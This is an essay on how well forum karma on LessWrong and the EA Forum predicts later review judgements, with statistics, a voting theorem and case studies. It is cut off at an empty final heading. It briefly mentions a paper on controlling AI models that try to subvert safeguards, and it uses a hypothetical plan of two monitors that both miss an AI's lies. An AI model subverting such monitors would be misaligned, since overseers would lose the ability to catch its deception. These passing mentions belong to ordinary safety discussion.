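Readers who vote on the two-monitor post in its first week may be unable to tell that its plan fails. They might know a year later if someone has built the two monitors by then and found that both miss the same lies. LessWrong asks its users for this kind of second judgement every winter in its Annual Review, and anyone can compare the results with karma.

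### How the Annual Review works

The Review that opened in December 2025 covered posts from 2024, so most were between one and two years old. *Are we full of bullshit?*, which announced it, describes three stages. First, users nominate posts by casting preliminary votes, and a post needs two positive votes to continue. For the next month, they review the posts, describing what each one got right or wrong and how they have used it. Posts with at least one review then go to a final vote.

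Unlike karma votes, review votes come out of a budget of 500 points per person. A vote of strength n, positive or negative, uses n(n + 1)/2 points, so a vote of 1 uses 1 point, a vote of 4 uses 10 and a vote of 9 uses 45. A voter has enough points to give fifty posts a 4 or eleven posts a 9.

LessWrong's users published 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671 of them. Of those, 196 ended up with at least one review and a positive vote total, so the later judgement covers about 4% of the year's posts. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted, though only 135 cast six or more votes.

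Karma also affects how much each user's review votes count. In earlier Reviews, votes from users with at least 1,000 karma counted three times as much as everyone else's. *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* replaced that threshold with a gradual scale, multiplying each review vote by the voter's strong-vote power. The organiser called karma "a pretty messy indicator" and didn't want high-karma users to have too much influence. But the old threshold gave more power than intended to people who had just reached 1,000 karma, and too little to those with a much longer record of good judgement.

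The 2024 Review kept the new scale, under which a review vote of 9 adds 81 points if it comes from a user with 10,000 karma and 9 points if it comes from a newcomer. The people with the most influence over karma therefore also have the most influence over the later judgement.

### Is the later judgement better?

LessWrong compares the Review to peer review, and says the delay gives time for hype to fade and flaws to surface. The budget may also help. In *Voting Phase of 2018 LW Review*, an organiser of the first Review argued that upvotes mostly reward posts for being exciting and comments mostly reward them for being controversial. The organiser expected Review votes to be more thoughtful, because voters have to decide whether one post is better than another.

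Voters don't have to reread the posts, though, or even have read them all. In the first Review, one respondent voted on about half of the 75 posts, and another cast weak votes on some they had mostly skimmed. Someone who votes from memory may partly be remembering how popular a post was.

Some alignment researchers doubt that a review process like this would catch errors in their field. In the discussion of *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), a call for LessWrong users to try reviewing the field's research, Rohin Shah argued that reviewers would have to reason better than the authors. He expected them to repeat old disagreements about which research is worth doing instead of checking the details. Buck Shlegeris agreed. Another commenter pointed out that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors, not fewer. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect them to find much.

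An organiser suggested that checking details may be most useful soon after publication, and that a two-year retrospective is better suited to the big picture. That seems right for the two-monitor post. Anyone who checks its multiplication can find the error on the first day, and waiting a year helps only if somebody tries the plan in the meantime.

The rules also discourage some criticism. A post needs only one review to reach the final vote, so a critic who is the first to review a bad post helps it advance. One user proposed that critical reviews shouldn't count towards this requirement. Another wanted an "anti-review" to look for popular posts that had turned out to be false. A defender of the Review replied that anyone can already find such posts by comparing karma with the Review's results. But a post can also drop out because nobody had time to review it, so this comparison would mix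 discredited posts with neglected ones.

Criticism of a successful post at least stays visible. *AI Control*, a paper about using AI models safely even if they try to subvert the safeguards, came first in the 2023 Review. Readers who browse the winners also see a summary of John Wentworth's case against that line of research. But *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* announced a longer discussion stage, partly because the leading posts weren't getting enough thorough, critical attention.

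### Seventy-five posts from 2018

The first Review produced the most useful data. According to *2018 Review*, 59 of the 430 eligible users voted on 75 posts, 20 of them about AI. The organisers published a spreadsheet with each post's karma and its total of review votes, and a reader calculated a correlation of 0.355 between the two.

An essay called "Affordance Widths" lowered that figure. Voters heavily downvoted it because of its author, and excluding it raises the correlation to 0.425. One of these voters later said that the essay's reasoning was merely mediocre, but that including it in a book of the site's best work would have sent a very bad message. Review votes, like karma, can therefore reflect something other than quality.

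The estimate is imprecise because only 74 posts were left. The standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.425 in a sample of that size is about 0.22 to 0.60.

The review totals were also quite noisy. The median post had 17 voters, and a change of 10 to 15 points could move it about ten places. One person spent 465 of their 500 points on a single vote of −30 against the post "Realism about Rationality". An author whose work was being ranked admitted to lowering all their votes by 2 points, partly because authors couldn't vote for their own work but could vote against competing posts. The organiser trusted the final order to within about ten places.

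Random error in the Review makes karma look like a worse predictor than it is. If a second group of 59 voters had judged the same posts, and its totals correlated with the first group's at 0.64, correcting for this error would raise karma's correlation with the Review from 0.425 to about 0.53 (0.425 / √0.64). Nobody has run a second vote, so the size of the correction is unknown.

### What a correlation of 0.425 means

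A correlation of 0.425 means that karma accounts for about 18% of the variation in review totals. An author may find it more useful to know how often the one of two posts with more karma also gets the higher review total.

If karma and review totals both follow normal distributions (and do so jointly), this has an exact answer. Take two posts at random and let u be the difference in their karma, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The difference in their review totals, scaled in the same way, is then:

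r × u + √(1 − r²) × v

Here v is everything about the later judgement that karma doesn't predict, and it is independent of u. Plot each pair of posts as a point with coordinates u and v. Every direction from the centre is equally likely, so the probability that the two differences have the same sign is the share of the full circle in which they do. That share is:

probability = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

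With r = 0.425, arcsin(r) is 0.439 radians, and the probability is 0.5 + 0.439/3.142, or about 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. The confidence interval for r of 0.22 to 0.60 gives a range of about 57% to 70%. Including "Affordance Widths" lowers the probability to 62%.

Bigger gaps in karma predict review results more reliably. Under the same assumptions, the post with more karma will also do better in the Review about 57% of the time when two posts differ by half a standard deviation in karma, and about 75% of the time when they differ by two. Karma is less reliable for picking out the best work, since only about 28% of posts in the top tenth by karma would also be in the top tenth by review votes. These percentages are approximate because real karma has a long upper tail, which a normal distribution lacks.

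### Why did the relation look weaker above 150 karma?

The reader who plotted the 2018 data saw a fairly linear relation up to about 150 karma and a much looser one above that. This looked like weak evidence of herding. If some posts collect upvotes mainly because they already have upvotes, the highest scores will depend most on luck and will be the least reliable predictors of how people judge the posts later.

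Popular posts get extra exposure on the front page, which would produce the same pattern even if no one copied other voters. The reader who suggested herding acknowledged this.

Another explanation is that the voting rules changed during the year. LessWrong introduced the choice between normal and strong votes on 1 June 2018. Until then, every vote counted at the voter's full strength, so the same readers could give a post much more karma in March than in September. Equal scores from the two months therefore represent different amounts of approval. Anyone with the spreadsheet could test this explanation by analysing the two periods separately, and the team planned to recalculate the old scores with the current vote strengths.

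High karma can also reflect interest that doesn't last. The highest-scoring post of 2018 was "Arbital Postmortem", about the failed website Arbital. It didn't feature in the Review, which suggests that few people found it useful afterwards.

Finally, the pattern may need no special cause, because correlations shrink when the range of scores is narrow. If karma and review totals were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.425 throughout, the correlation among the top fifth of posts by karma would be about 0.21. The long upper tail of real karma would make the drop smaller. The top fifth of this sample is 15 posts, too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.21 from zero. Another reader thought the plot looked fine apart from three extreme posts at the top of the Review's ranking.

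Herding may well have affected these scores, since it occurred in random-vote experiments on other sites. But the 2018 plot is almost no further evidence of herding, because at least four other explanations fit the plot equally well.

### Shared voters, unequal readership and missing posts

The two measures in the 2018 comparison share many voters. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in that Review, and their powerful votes had also helped to set the original scores. If a reader misses the mistake in the two-monitor post, upvotes it in January and votes for it again in the Review, the same mistake raises both scores and the correlation between them. One user asked for the voting page to show each person's past karma votes as a reminder. The organiser liked the idea, although it would make the second judgement even less independent of the first.

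Readership also affects both karma and review totals. Voters left about 71% of their review votes at neutral, often presumably because they hadn't read the post. Among the rest, positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 4.8 to 1, so an extra reader usually raised a post's total. Posts with high karma tend to have more readers, which alone can create a correlation between karma and review totals, as it can between karma and agreement scores on comments. This effect is hard to correct for in the review data because a neutral vote could come from someone who hadn't read the post or from someone who had read it and had no strong opinion.

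Shared voters and unequal readership both make karma look like a better predictor than it is, but the choice of posts probably has the opposite effect. LessWrong had about 1,500 posts in 2018, and the comparison covers the 75 that received two nominations. A post with 300 karma could easily get two nominations because so many people had read it, while a post with 20 karma got them only if two people still remembered it and thought it important. The low-karma posts in the sample were therefore unusually good, which weakens the relation between karma and the later judgement.

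A mistake in the voting page may have weakened it slightly further. For the first half of the voting period, the page listed the posts with the fewest nominations first, and 15–30% more people voted on those than on posts elsewhere in the list.

### Later Reviews and alignment posts

The second Review had 88 voters and 116 posts. In *2019 Review*, Oliver Habryka reported "little correlation" between karma and the results in both years, without giving a figure. He considered this an important sanity check, because a Review that reproduced the karma ranking wouldn't be worth the effort. The check is necessary, but a low correlation can't show that the Review is a better measure of quality than karma, since a random ranking would correlate with karma even less. The 2018 correlation was also around 0.4, which is modest rather than absent.

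Nobody seems to have published a correlation for any later Review, or for alignment posts alone. The 2018 spreadsheet could be used to calculate one for the 20 AI posts, but the estimate would be too imprecise to be of much use. If the correlation were 0.425, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.73.

Alignment specialists rank posts differently from other users in the Reviews. When the organisers counted only Alignment Forum users' votes in the 2018 Review, the technical post "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon-Free?" rose into the overall top ten. In the 2020 Review, voters overall put microCOVID.org, a post about estimating the risk of catching Covid, first by a wide margin, but Alignment Forum users clearly preferred a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. An alignment post's place in the Review therefore depends partly on how many specialists vote.

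Specialists also disagree with one another. A colleague of Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote "Thoughts on Human Models", called it one of the five or so most important AI safety posts of the previous five years and was surprised that it ranked so low in the 2019 results. Garrabrant was disappointed but not surprised, because the post warned against building AI systems that model humans but offered no workable alternative. Another researcher found most of its arguments unconvincing. The colleague regretted not writing a review, partly because even a short one might have started a proper argument before the vote. The post may have ranked low because voters had considered the case for it and rejected it, or because hardly anyone had made that case to them.

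When the team considered a separate Review for alignment after the first year, one researcher warned that it would mainly represent one school of thought. He could name only four people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI who really took part in the Alignment Forum. He thought each school's ratings of the other's work would have little to do with how useful the work was. If so, karma could predict the Forum's later opinion quite well and still be a poor guide to what other alignment researchers value.

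### Comparisons from the Effective Altruism Forum

The EA Forum held a similar exercise, the Decade Review, for everything written up to 2020. Users nominated 592 posts, according to *Decade Review update posts need 1 review to advance*. Each post then needed a written review to reach the final vote, so that people would reconsider it and it wouldn't just be "riding on [its] original karma".

In *Karma Police*, Nathan Young compared the results of the Decade Review with karma and found a correlation of 0.47. He looked for the review's top 150 entries in a list of the forum's top 371 posts by karma, which the forum had adjusted because older posts had fewer potential voters. Over half of the 150 weren't on the list, so Young gave each of these a karma rank of 1,000.

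That choice has a large effect on the result. Posts that were really 372nd and 3,000th by karma would both receive a rank of 1,000, and the one-place difference between the 371st and 372nd posts would become a difference of 629. Because more than half the posts are tied at 1,000, the correlation mostly reflects whether a post reached the top 371, rather than the order of the others. Young called his work mediocre and invited people to improve on it.

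The comparison also left out every post that had high karma but finished below 150th in the Decade Review, and those posts matter most for judging whether karma overrates some work. The nominations weren't independent of karma either, as a commenter on *Forum Review the best of EA 2011 2020* mentioned being able to sort posts not yet nominated by their scores. Young's 0.47 is therefore a rough sign that the two rankings are related, but it doesn't show that karma works better on the EA Forum than on LessWrong.

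Vasco Grilo compared karma with Nuño Sempere's estimates of impact in *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*. Sempere had assessed the first ten winners of a forum prize in "quality-adjusted research papers", a unit meant to express how much a piece of work contributes. Across the eight posts Grilo analysed, the correlation between karma and estimated impact was 0.43. Using the logarithm, square root or square of karma gave correlations between 0.42 and 0.45.

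Eight posts are too few to support much of a conclusion. If karma and impact were unrelated, a sample of this size would produce a correlation at least this strong about 28% of the time. The 95% interval runs from roughly −0.39 to 0.87, or from a moderate negative relation to a very strong positive one. All the posts had won a prize, and one person had estimated the impact of all of them. Grilo presented the results as very preliminary and thought the model's predictions were poor. Under the model, a particularly valuable paper would be worth 475 karma, whereas he would have put it at something like 10,000.

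The correlations from 2018, from Young and from Grilo all lie between 0.35 and 0.47. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grilo's result could have fallen almost anywhere by chance and Young's depends on the arbitrary rank of 1,000.

### Grades from language models

A Review takes at least a year and many volunteers. Language models can grade thousands of posts in an afternoon, which would provide a much larger sample if the grades were accurate. In 2025, Matt Brooks, Alejandro Botas and Rob Gordon described an attempt to grade EA Forum posts this way. Botas gave a model every fourth post since the start of 2024, each with a scoring guide and some context from earlier posts. The model scored each post from 1 to 10 on qualities such as reasoning, use of evidence and overall "epistemic quality", meaning roughly how well the post helps readers form accurate beliefs.

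The grades correlated positively with karma. With a simple prompt, grades from the stronger models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series correlated more closely with karma than those from the weaker models. A more careful prompt also raised the correlation. Botas concluded that the grades partly tracked real quality. He doubted that the models had simply memorised the scores, because the correlations were about the same for posts published after the models' training data ended.

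A commenter objected that the models might be rewarding tone or complex language, which also help a post earn karma. Stronger models would presumably be better at detecting these too, so their higher correlations with karma could reflect either style or epistemic quality. The commenter proposed asking the models to grade how articulate or well structured each post was. If those grades matched karma just as closely, the case for epistemic quality as the explanation would be much weaker. Another reader noticed that the system gave an especially high grade to a news update with job listings, which suggests that it wasn't assessing reasoning carefully.

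Botas partly accepted the criticism and thought the models' grades were probably a worse measure of quality than karma. He thought the grades still reflected what he asked for, because quality grades correlated more with karma, while controversy grades correlated more with the number of comments. That is some evidence that the models weren't just scoring good writing in both cases, but tone could still explain much of the correlation between quality grades and karma.

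The project's results also can't validate karma, because Brooks and colleagues used karma to validate the models. They left out any grade for accuracy or truthfulness, which they found difficult to define in practice. A model could therefore give the two-monitor post high marks for clarity and helpfulness without checking whether the two monitors fail independently. To find out what the grades measure, the team would need expert judgements of the same posts, and Botas said collecting them was probably the best next step.

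### How often do two committees agree?

A correlation of about 0.4 between two judgements of the same work may be less weak than it sounds, because formal peer review isn't very consistent either. In 2014, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which made different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, the committees disagreed on 23%. In both years, a paper that one committee accepted had about an even chance, or slightly less, of being accepted by the other.

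These percentages can't be compared directly with a correlation, because a disagreement rate depends on how many papers the committees accept. In 2014 each committee accepted about 22.5%. Two committees choosing that share at random would both reject most papers and disagree on only about 35% (2 × 0.225 × 0.775), which is the baseline for judging the actual rate of 26%.

If each committee's opinions of the papers follow a normal distribution and the committee accepts everything above a cut-off, the 2014 result implies a correlation of roughly 0.44 between the two committees' underlying opinions, and the 2021 result implies roughly 0.56. Karma's correlation of 0.425 with the 2018 Review is close to the lower figure.

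The similarity doesn't show that karma is as good as a conference committee. The NeurIPS committees worked separately and at the same time, so their agreement measures how reliable one round of reviewing is. The 2018 Review took place at least a year after most of the original votes, which gave opinions time to change, but many of the same people voted both times. The NeurIPS comparison also used a sample of all submissions, while the LessWrong comparison included only posts that users had nominated. A closer equivalent to the NeurIPS experiment would be to have two groups of LessWrong users who had never seen the posts or their karma hold separate Reviews.

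## Do votes reward correct reasoning or broad appeal?

A correlation between karma and a later vote can't show that either is accurate, because both groups of voters could be wrong about the same posts. To judge whether votes are accurate, it helps to know when a large group of voters should be right more often than one of its members.

### When a crowd can judge truth

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the standard answer in 1785. His jury theorem applies to an odd number of voters, n, who choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability p, and one voter's mistake makes another's no more or less likely. The probability that the majority is right is then:

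P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, so each term is the probability that exactly k of them are right. As the group grows, P rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if p is below one half. With 25 voters, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, and about 15% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

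Variation in the difficulty of research posts weakens the case for trusting a crowd. Suppose readers judge easy posts correctly 80% of the time and hard ones 40% of the time, and half of all posts are hard. A single reader is then right about 60% of posts. A majority of 25 readers gets nearly all the easy posts right but only 15% of the hard ones, so it is right about 58% of the time overall, slightly less often than one reader. With 101 readers, overall accuracy drops to 51%.

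Shared beliefs are another problem, because many alignment researchers learned the subject from the same few essays and tend to overlook the same gaps. If the correlation between any two readers' errors is ρ, then by the standard formula for correlated measurements, n readers are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, 25 readers are equivalent to 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2), or about 4.3 independent readers. Adding more readers barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/0.2 = 5.

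### What readers mean by an upvote

The theorem also assumes that everyone votes and that each vote reflects what the voter thinks is true. LessWrong asks readers what they want to see more of, and most of them don't vote. Suppose 200 people read the two-monitor post, the imaginary essay whose author wrongly multiplies two miss rates. Forty miss the error and upvote, ten notice it and downvote, and the other 150 notice it but don't vote. The post gains 30 points even though four in five readers noticed the error.

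One EA Forum user wrote that an upvote there might mean that the voter agrees, finds the argument rigorous, learned something new, feels good after reading, wants the author to keep writing, or belongs to the author's faction. He thought karma should mean only that a post is worth reading. That standard is much easier to meet than rigour, but in his view the forum often fell short of it. Agreement votes record agreement separately from karma, but LessWrong offers them only on comments.

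### Shah's warning about popular posts

Rohin Shah's list of badly reasoned posts came from his ordinary reading. He reported that perhaps once or twice a month he saw a fairly highly upvoted post whose reasoning he considered basically wrong. He meant cases where the author probably already knew enough to avoid the mistake, so a post that was reasonable when written but later refuted by new evidence wouldn't count.

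Sometimes he wrote a comment explaining the error. He said that if he did this for every such post, readers could still rely on karma as a guide to sound reasoning, but that it took a lot of work and he had other uses for his time. So whether a post's score reflects its reasoning may depend on whether one person had time to reply. He thought others would probably have made his points on the posts he graded as weak examples, but not on the rest.

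Shah didn't say how many popular posts he had read, so "once or twice a month" can't be converted into a failure rate. Another EA Forum user tried to estimate one from 20 randomly chosen high-karma posts. He guessed that Shah would find significant reasoning problems in about 30% of high-karma posts, with a 90% interval from 10% to 50%. Random selection makes this estimate more informative than a list of bad examples, but it is still one person's guess about another's judgement, and the sample included no low-karma posts for comparison.

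Shah's verdicts are open to challenge too. One reader pointed out that much of his criticism of a post on recommender systems relied on the claim that news articles are a poor guide to the truth, and asked for data. Shah replied that the articles he had checked were usually not very accurate beyond mundane facts, but that he had no convenient list that would persuade others. He also had other reasons for dismissing the two articles. Some of the errors he found are mistakes in logic, but others depend on how far a source should be trusted.

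#### Do voters miss errors or forgive them?

Another participant in the thread thought forum members shouldn't upvote a badly reasoned post even if they agreed with its conclusion. Shah assumed that people who upvoted such posts hadn't noticed the bad reasoning. As evidence, he said a post's karma sometimes started to fall after he explained the problem. He thought this might have happened with most of his examples, but he hadn't tracked it carefully. The other participant accepted that some voters miss errors altogether, but suspected that others half notice them and give them too little weight because they like the conclusion.

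Falling karma favours Shah's explanation, since voters who had already seen and forgiven an error would have no reason to change their votes. But Shah is a well-known DeepMind researcher, and some readers may have followed his opinion without checking it. His comment could also have persuaded later readers to downvote while the original voters never came back. The number of votes would help to show whether early voters changed their minds, because it falls when they withdraw their upvotes and rises when new readers downvote, while the score falls either way.

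Participants suggested ways to make corrections count for more. One wanted a vote to be worth two or three times as much if the voter also left a comment, so that people would have to work out their reasons. Another proposed a warning light beside any post with less karma than one of its comments, or a $1,000 prize for the commenter. In his experience, such a comment is a surprisingly good sign that the post has a serious flaw, though he thought this might stop being true if people started gaming it for a reward.

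### A featured post and its correction

One of Shah's corrections on LessWrong shows how readers can miss errors in a popular post even when they know enough to catch them. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* summarised an interview with DeepMind's director of neuroscience research and a 2018 paper from his group. The researchers had trained a neural network with a memory using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The network then seemed to run a second learning algorithm, and it kept improving at new tasks even after the researchers had frozen its connections.

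Some readers took this as evidence that "mesa-optimisation" was likely and hard to avoid. Mesa-optimisation occurs when a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve an objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. A moderator curated the post, and it reached 58 Alignment Forum karma. Shah said no post had ever scored higher there.

Shah, who had trained in the field, replied that the result followed from very basic theory. The experiments used bandit problems, in which an agent faces several slot machines and doesn't know which pays best. Suppose one of two machines pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. An agent that ignores its past rewards wins half the time on average. An agent that tries one machine once, keeps playing it if it pays, and otherwise switches permanently ends up on the better machine 90% of the time and wins 82% of its later plays. The best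 strategy therefore has to "learn" from past rewards.

Reinforcement learning tends to find good strategies for problems like this, so a specialist should expect a network that adapts to its rewards. Shah therefore thought readers had no reason to change their minds about mesa-optimisation. He offered three possible explanations for the post's success: the forum's readers didn't know reinforcement learning, they upvoted whatever supported their side, or they believed posts without checking. He had no strong view on which was the main cause but guessed that readers either hadn't checked the details or had checked them without knowing enough to object.

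Shah soon added a note that the post was already receiving downvotes. He hadn't wanted this, because he blamed the community and not the author, and he felt that downvoting people implies they should feel bad about what they wrote. Another reader asked why he wouldn't want a lower score if the high one was part of the problem. Shah conceded that readers could take back their upvotes, though he realised the author would see the same drop either way. The moderator edited the notice that had featured the post to say he no longer particularly endorsed it, and admitted that he hadn't checked Shah's argument either. A commenter who had called the result "a big deal" became less sure.

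The votes and the endorsement both shifted in line with Shah's argument, but only after the post had been featured and had influenced another post. The delay is surprising because at least one expert had seen the problem earlier. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced mesa-optimisation, agreed that the result was not new evidence for it. He had told a colleague so in conversation, then upvoted the post anyway to encourage people on the forum to engage with academic research. He didn't comment because he felt he would only be repeating what he had already written.

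Shah had noticed the post when it first came out, guessed from the title what was wrong with it, and not bothered to open it. The moderator had relied mainly on two colleagues' judgement, partly because he hadn't seen much disagreement. One reader defended upvoting featured or high-karma posts without reading them carefully, arguing that those labels ought to guarantee quality. Each person had a sensible reason, but the resulting high score reflected very little independent checking.

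The post's author, however, pointed out that the DeepMind researchers had seemed surprised by their own result, although nearly all had published on machine learning before, and that an OpenAI team had described a similar result in much the same terms. Shah admitted that this counted against his claim that any specialist would find the result obvious. He also accepted the description of the network as having learned a learning algorithm, and objected only to how strongly people had reacted. Another commenter thought readers who didn't know the theory could reasonably learn something from the result. Voters had rewarded a mostly accurate summary, but many readers drew too strong a conclusion from it.

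Another commenter noted that newer posts had an advantage, because votes gain weight as users gain karma and the number of Alignment Forum voters had been growing. He regarded the difference between this post's record score and those of four others above 50 as noise. The post was still among the forum's most popular, and Shah thought there was a 98% chance that most of the people who upvoted it had not understood the point.

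### Can forum readers check technical detail?

The Botvinick post needed only undergraduate theory, but much alignment research needs more. Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, raised the question of who could check that research when he called for users to review alignment posts. Many people had told him they wanted the field to have more of a review process. He had hesitated to create an official one, partly because alignment researchers don't yet agree on what counts as good work. He suggested the Annual Review as a test.

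Shah and Buck Shlegeris both had doubts about reviewers' reasoning. Shah also thought that comments on the forum's existing posts rarely dealt well with details, and that the typical commenter didn't know enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper.

A member of the site's team replied that Shah and Shlegeris presumably reasoned better than the writers who frustrated them, so they could write the missing reviews themselves. He also listed five of the alignment posts leading the preliminary vote and guessed that only one or two had the faults Shah described. Shah answered that he had written several technical reviews in the previous six months. He said he gave most of his feedback privately, on papers, because a public version would take perhaps ten times the work. It would have to make sense to people with very different backgrounds, and he would hold himself to a higher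 standard.

So the field may lack time as much as knowledge. It has people who can find the errors, but they often send their findings straight to the author, so voters don't see them. Shah valued detailed reviews mainly because they save other readers work. Once someone points out where a paper's evidence is stronger or weaker than it looks, readers only have to judge that assessment, which is much easier than making it themselves.

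Another participant divided reviewing into judging whether research is worth doing and checking its details. He thought people on the forum did plenty of the first but little of the second, whereas academic reviewers did both. Shah agreed about the forum and added that academic reviewers spend most of their effort on the details. Expertise is also narrow, so even an audience of alignment researchers will include few people qualified to judge any one post. Someone who works on the mathematical theory of agents, for example, may be poorly qualified to criticise a paper on the inner workings of neural networks.

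A few qualified judges are enough if everyone else abstains. Suppose five specialists each have a 90% chance of spotting whether a proof is valid. A majority of them will be right about 99% of the time. Add twenty readers who can't follow the proof and vote at random, and the majority of all 25 will be right only about 80% of the time. If those twenty readers share a preference for the conclusion, accuracy can fall far below 80%, because their errors no longer cancel out.

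These opinions about readers' competence are all impressions, and the people who expressed them disagree about much else in alignment, but nobody in the discussion argued that ordinary voters were checking proofs. One critic thought LessWrong was probably a worse system for safety research than academic publishing. Habryka replied that he had neglected the Alignment Forum's design for quite a while and didn't think things were working that well either, though his main criticisms were probably different from the critic's.

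### Topics that everyone can judge

Even if every voter judges honestly and competently, posts with larger potential audiences will score higher. If every vote is worth 1 point, a post's score is roughly:

karma = N × (u − d)

If each vote counts for one point, a post's karma is N(u − d), where N is the number of people who see the post and feel able to judge it, u is the share of them who upvote, and d is the share who downvote. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts, and 30% of those who feel able to judge each post upvote it and none downvote it. If 900 can judge a post about how to welcome newcomers to alignment research, it gets 270 karma. If 60 can judge a post about a proof, it gets 18. Their audiences rate them equally, but the first post has fifteen times the karma. Even if only 5% of its audience upvoted it, the post about newcomers would get 45 karma, which is still more than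 the post about the proof.

Showing every post to the same number of people wouldn't correct this. Both posts in the example had 1,000 viewers, so they would differ just as much in the kind of equal-exposure experiment that Stoddard used to define quality. An accurate comparison would require knowing who felt qualified to vote, which the voting system doesn't record.

Two members of the EA Forum's team argued that karma on their site favors posts with broad appeal. Users care about different subjects, such as global health, animal welfare or forecasting, but nearly all of them have opinions about the effective altruism movement itself. The ten highest-scoring posts of 2022 were all about the community, although community posts received less than a third of that year's karma. The two team members called these "lowest-common-denominator" posts and compared the effect to "bike-shedding", in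 which groups spend more time on easy decisions than on important ones.

One of their worries was what authors would learn from karma. Someone who writes carefully about a problem with randomised trials may get a little appreciation and a few questions. A quick complaint about the site's font may earn the same person much more karma, because everybody has an opinion about it. Over time, the author may conclude that the community values such complaints more, and write accordingly. Visitors who judge the site by its top posts also get a distorted picture of it.

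Several readers thought the scores were fine. One argued that high karma reliably indicated that a post was interesting and accessible, which was what she wanted to know. The score would be less useful to her if long technical treatises ranked highest. She thought many good posts received low karma but bad ones rarely received high karma, and that most readers would never be qualified to assess a specialised post anyway. Another said that a community site should reward what interests its community.

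The reader who defended popular posts made a good case for using karma as a guide to what to read, and the EA Forum team members largely shared that aim. One of them replied that she didn't need a post's karma to match its importance, as long as people saw the posts they would find most useful. But the reader also acknowledged that something can be interesting, accessible and wrong. Karma is little help to an alignment researcher who wants to know whether her proof is valid, because it depends mainly on how many people could follow the introduction.

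Five votes on an obscure technical post could be better evidence that it is correct than a hundred votes on a popular one. Under the jury theorem, it takes about 135 readers who are each right 60% of the time to match the accuracy of five specialists who are each right 90% of the time.

One commenter wanted the formula to consider the proportion of upvotes, so that it would no longer treat 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes as equal to 20 upvotes and no downvotes. Another suggested dividing karma by views, which would help a good post with a dull title. Neither would fully solve the problem for specialist work, since many people who open a technical post leave without feeling able to judge it. One user, who mostly read community posts because they took less energy, compensated by saving nearly all his upvotes for technical ones.

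### Hard work and quick takes

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, noticed that the posts he worked hardest on did not get more karma. He spent about a month of full-time work on two posts about social status, which got 71 and 36 karma. He then wrote three short posts in a few hours each, which got 57, 60 and 121. He estimated that the short posts took about a twentieth of the effort.

The quick posts averaged 79 karma and the laborious ones 53.5. Excluding the quick post that reached 121 lowers the quick average to 58.5, so these five posts are stronger evidence that extra work didn't help than that it hurt. Byrnes said the pattern matched his usual experience. He thought a month's work tended to fill a post with technical details that weren't fun to read, whereas a few hours produced stories, rants and wild speculation. If he wanted karma, he would choose a clickbait title, join a current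 argument, support beliefs that were already popular on the site and keep the text easy to read. None of these choices would make a post more likely to be correct.

Other writers had the same experience in November 2025 at Inkhaven, an event whose participants published a blog post every day for a month. *Writing advice: why people like your quick bullshit takes* (2025), by one of the event's coaches, describes participants who were pleased that something they wrote was popular but disappointed that the carefully researched essays they had meant to write for years had gone mostly unread.

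A commenter on the coach's post was confused by this, because in his experience effort and attention clearly went together. Another writer's results fell in between. Three posts he had worked hard on got 2, 44 and 57 karma, but three others got 241, 295 and 336. One quick post got 163, the average of the six laborious ones. He had written the three successful posts for LessWrong readers, asking himself how to make each idea most interesting to them. Of the three that did badly, one was for a broader audience and another made a narrow technical point that few people needed.

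These authors picked their own examples, so the results can't show how effort and karma are related across the site. EA Forum posts with at least 125 karma averaged 2,600 words, compared with 1,235 for all posts, but a long post may have taken less work than a short one. The difference may arise because thorough arguments need more space, or because readers mistake length for thoroughness.

Effort doesn't guarantee correctness either. The two-monitor post could get a better diagram, more references and answers to every objection its author could think of after another month of work, and still mistakenly multiply the two miss rates. In an argument about whether long posts deserve more credit than comments, one LessWrong user called it a serious mistake to value effort for its own sake. Another replied that people typically put 10 to 100 times as much work into a post as into a comment. Both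 can be right, since rewarding effort may encourage people to write more without making their conclusions any truer.

Byrnes stopped caring much about karma. He preferred to judge a post by whether his earlier self would have learned a lot from it or whether it had advanced one of his long-term projects. He was proud of several posts that had scored very badly. Another user objected that karma affects how many people read a post, so an author who wants readers can't ignore it.

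## What can an independent researcher learn from the votes on a post?

An author can ignore karma, as Byrnes did, but a researcher working alone may have little other feedback. For each post, LessWrong shows her a score, the number of votes and any comments. She can use these together to rule out some explanations of how the post did, and she can often rule out more by asking a few readers a specific question.

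### Few votes and no comments

Suppose the two-monitor post had 7 karma from four votes and no replies after a week. Perhaps hardly anyone saw it, or people saw the title and scrolled past, or they opened the post and found the argument obvious, unconvincing or too technical to judge.

Authors on the Alignment Forum have found silence just as hard to interpret. When the alignment researcher Adam Shimi asked which posts deserved a proper review, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review* (2021), several people suggested their own. Few readers had engaged with Gordon Seidoh Worley's proposed method for choosing between approaches to safety, and he couldn't tell whether they disagreed, thought it was too obvious or had some other reason. Charlie Steiner had received no feedback on a post that he still found fairly interesting.

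The author can't tell from the votes why the post got only four, but she can learn more by asking two or three people who work on monitoring to read it and tell her in a sentence what it claims. If they had never come across it, the problem was probably exposure. If they had seen it and skipped it, the title or the opening may be the problem. If they can't state the claim after reading, the writing is probably unclear. If someone names an earlier paper with the same result, the work isn't new.

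### A middling score from many voters

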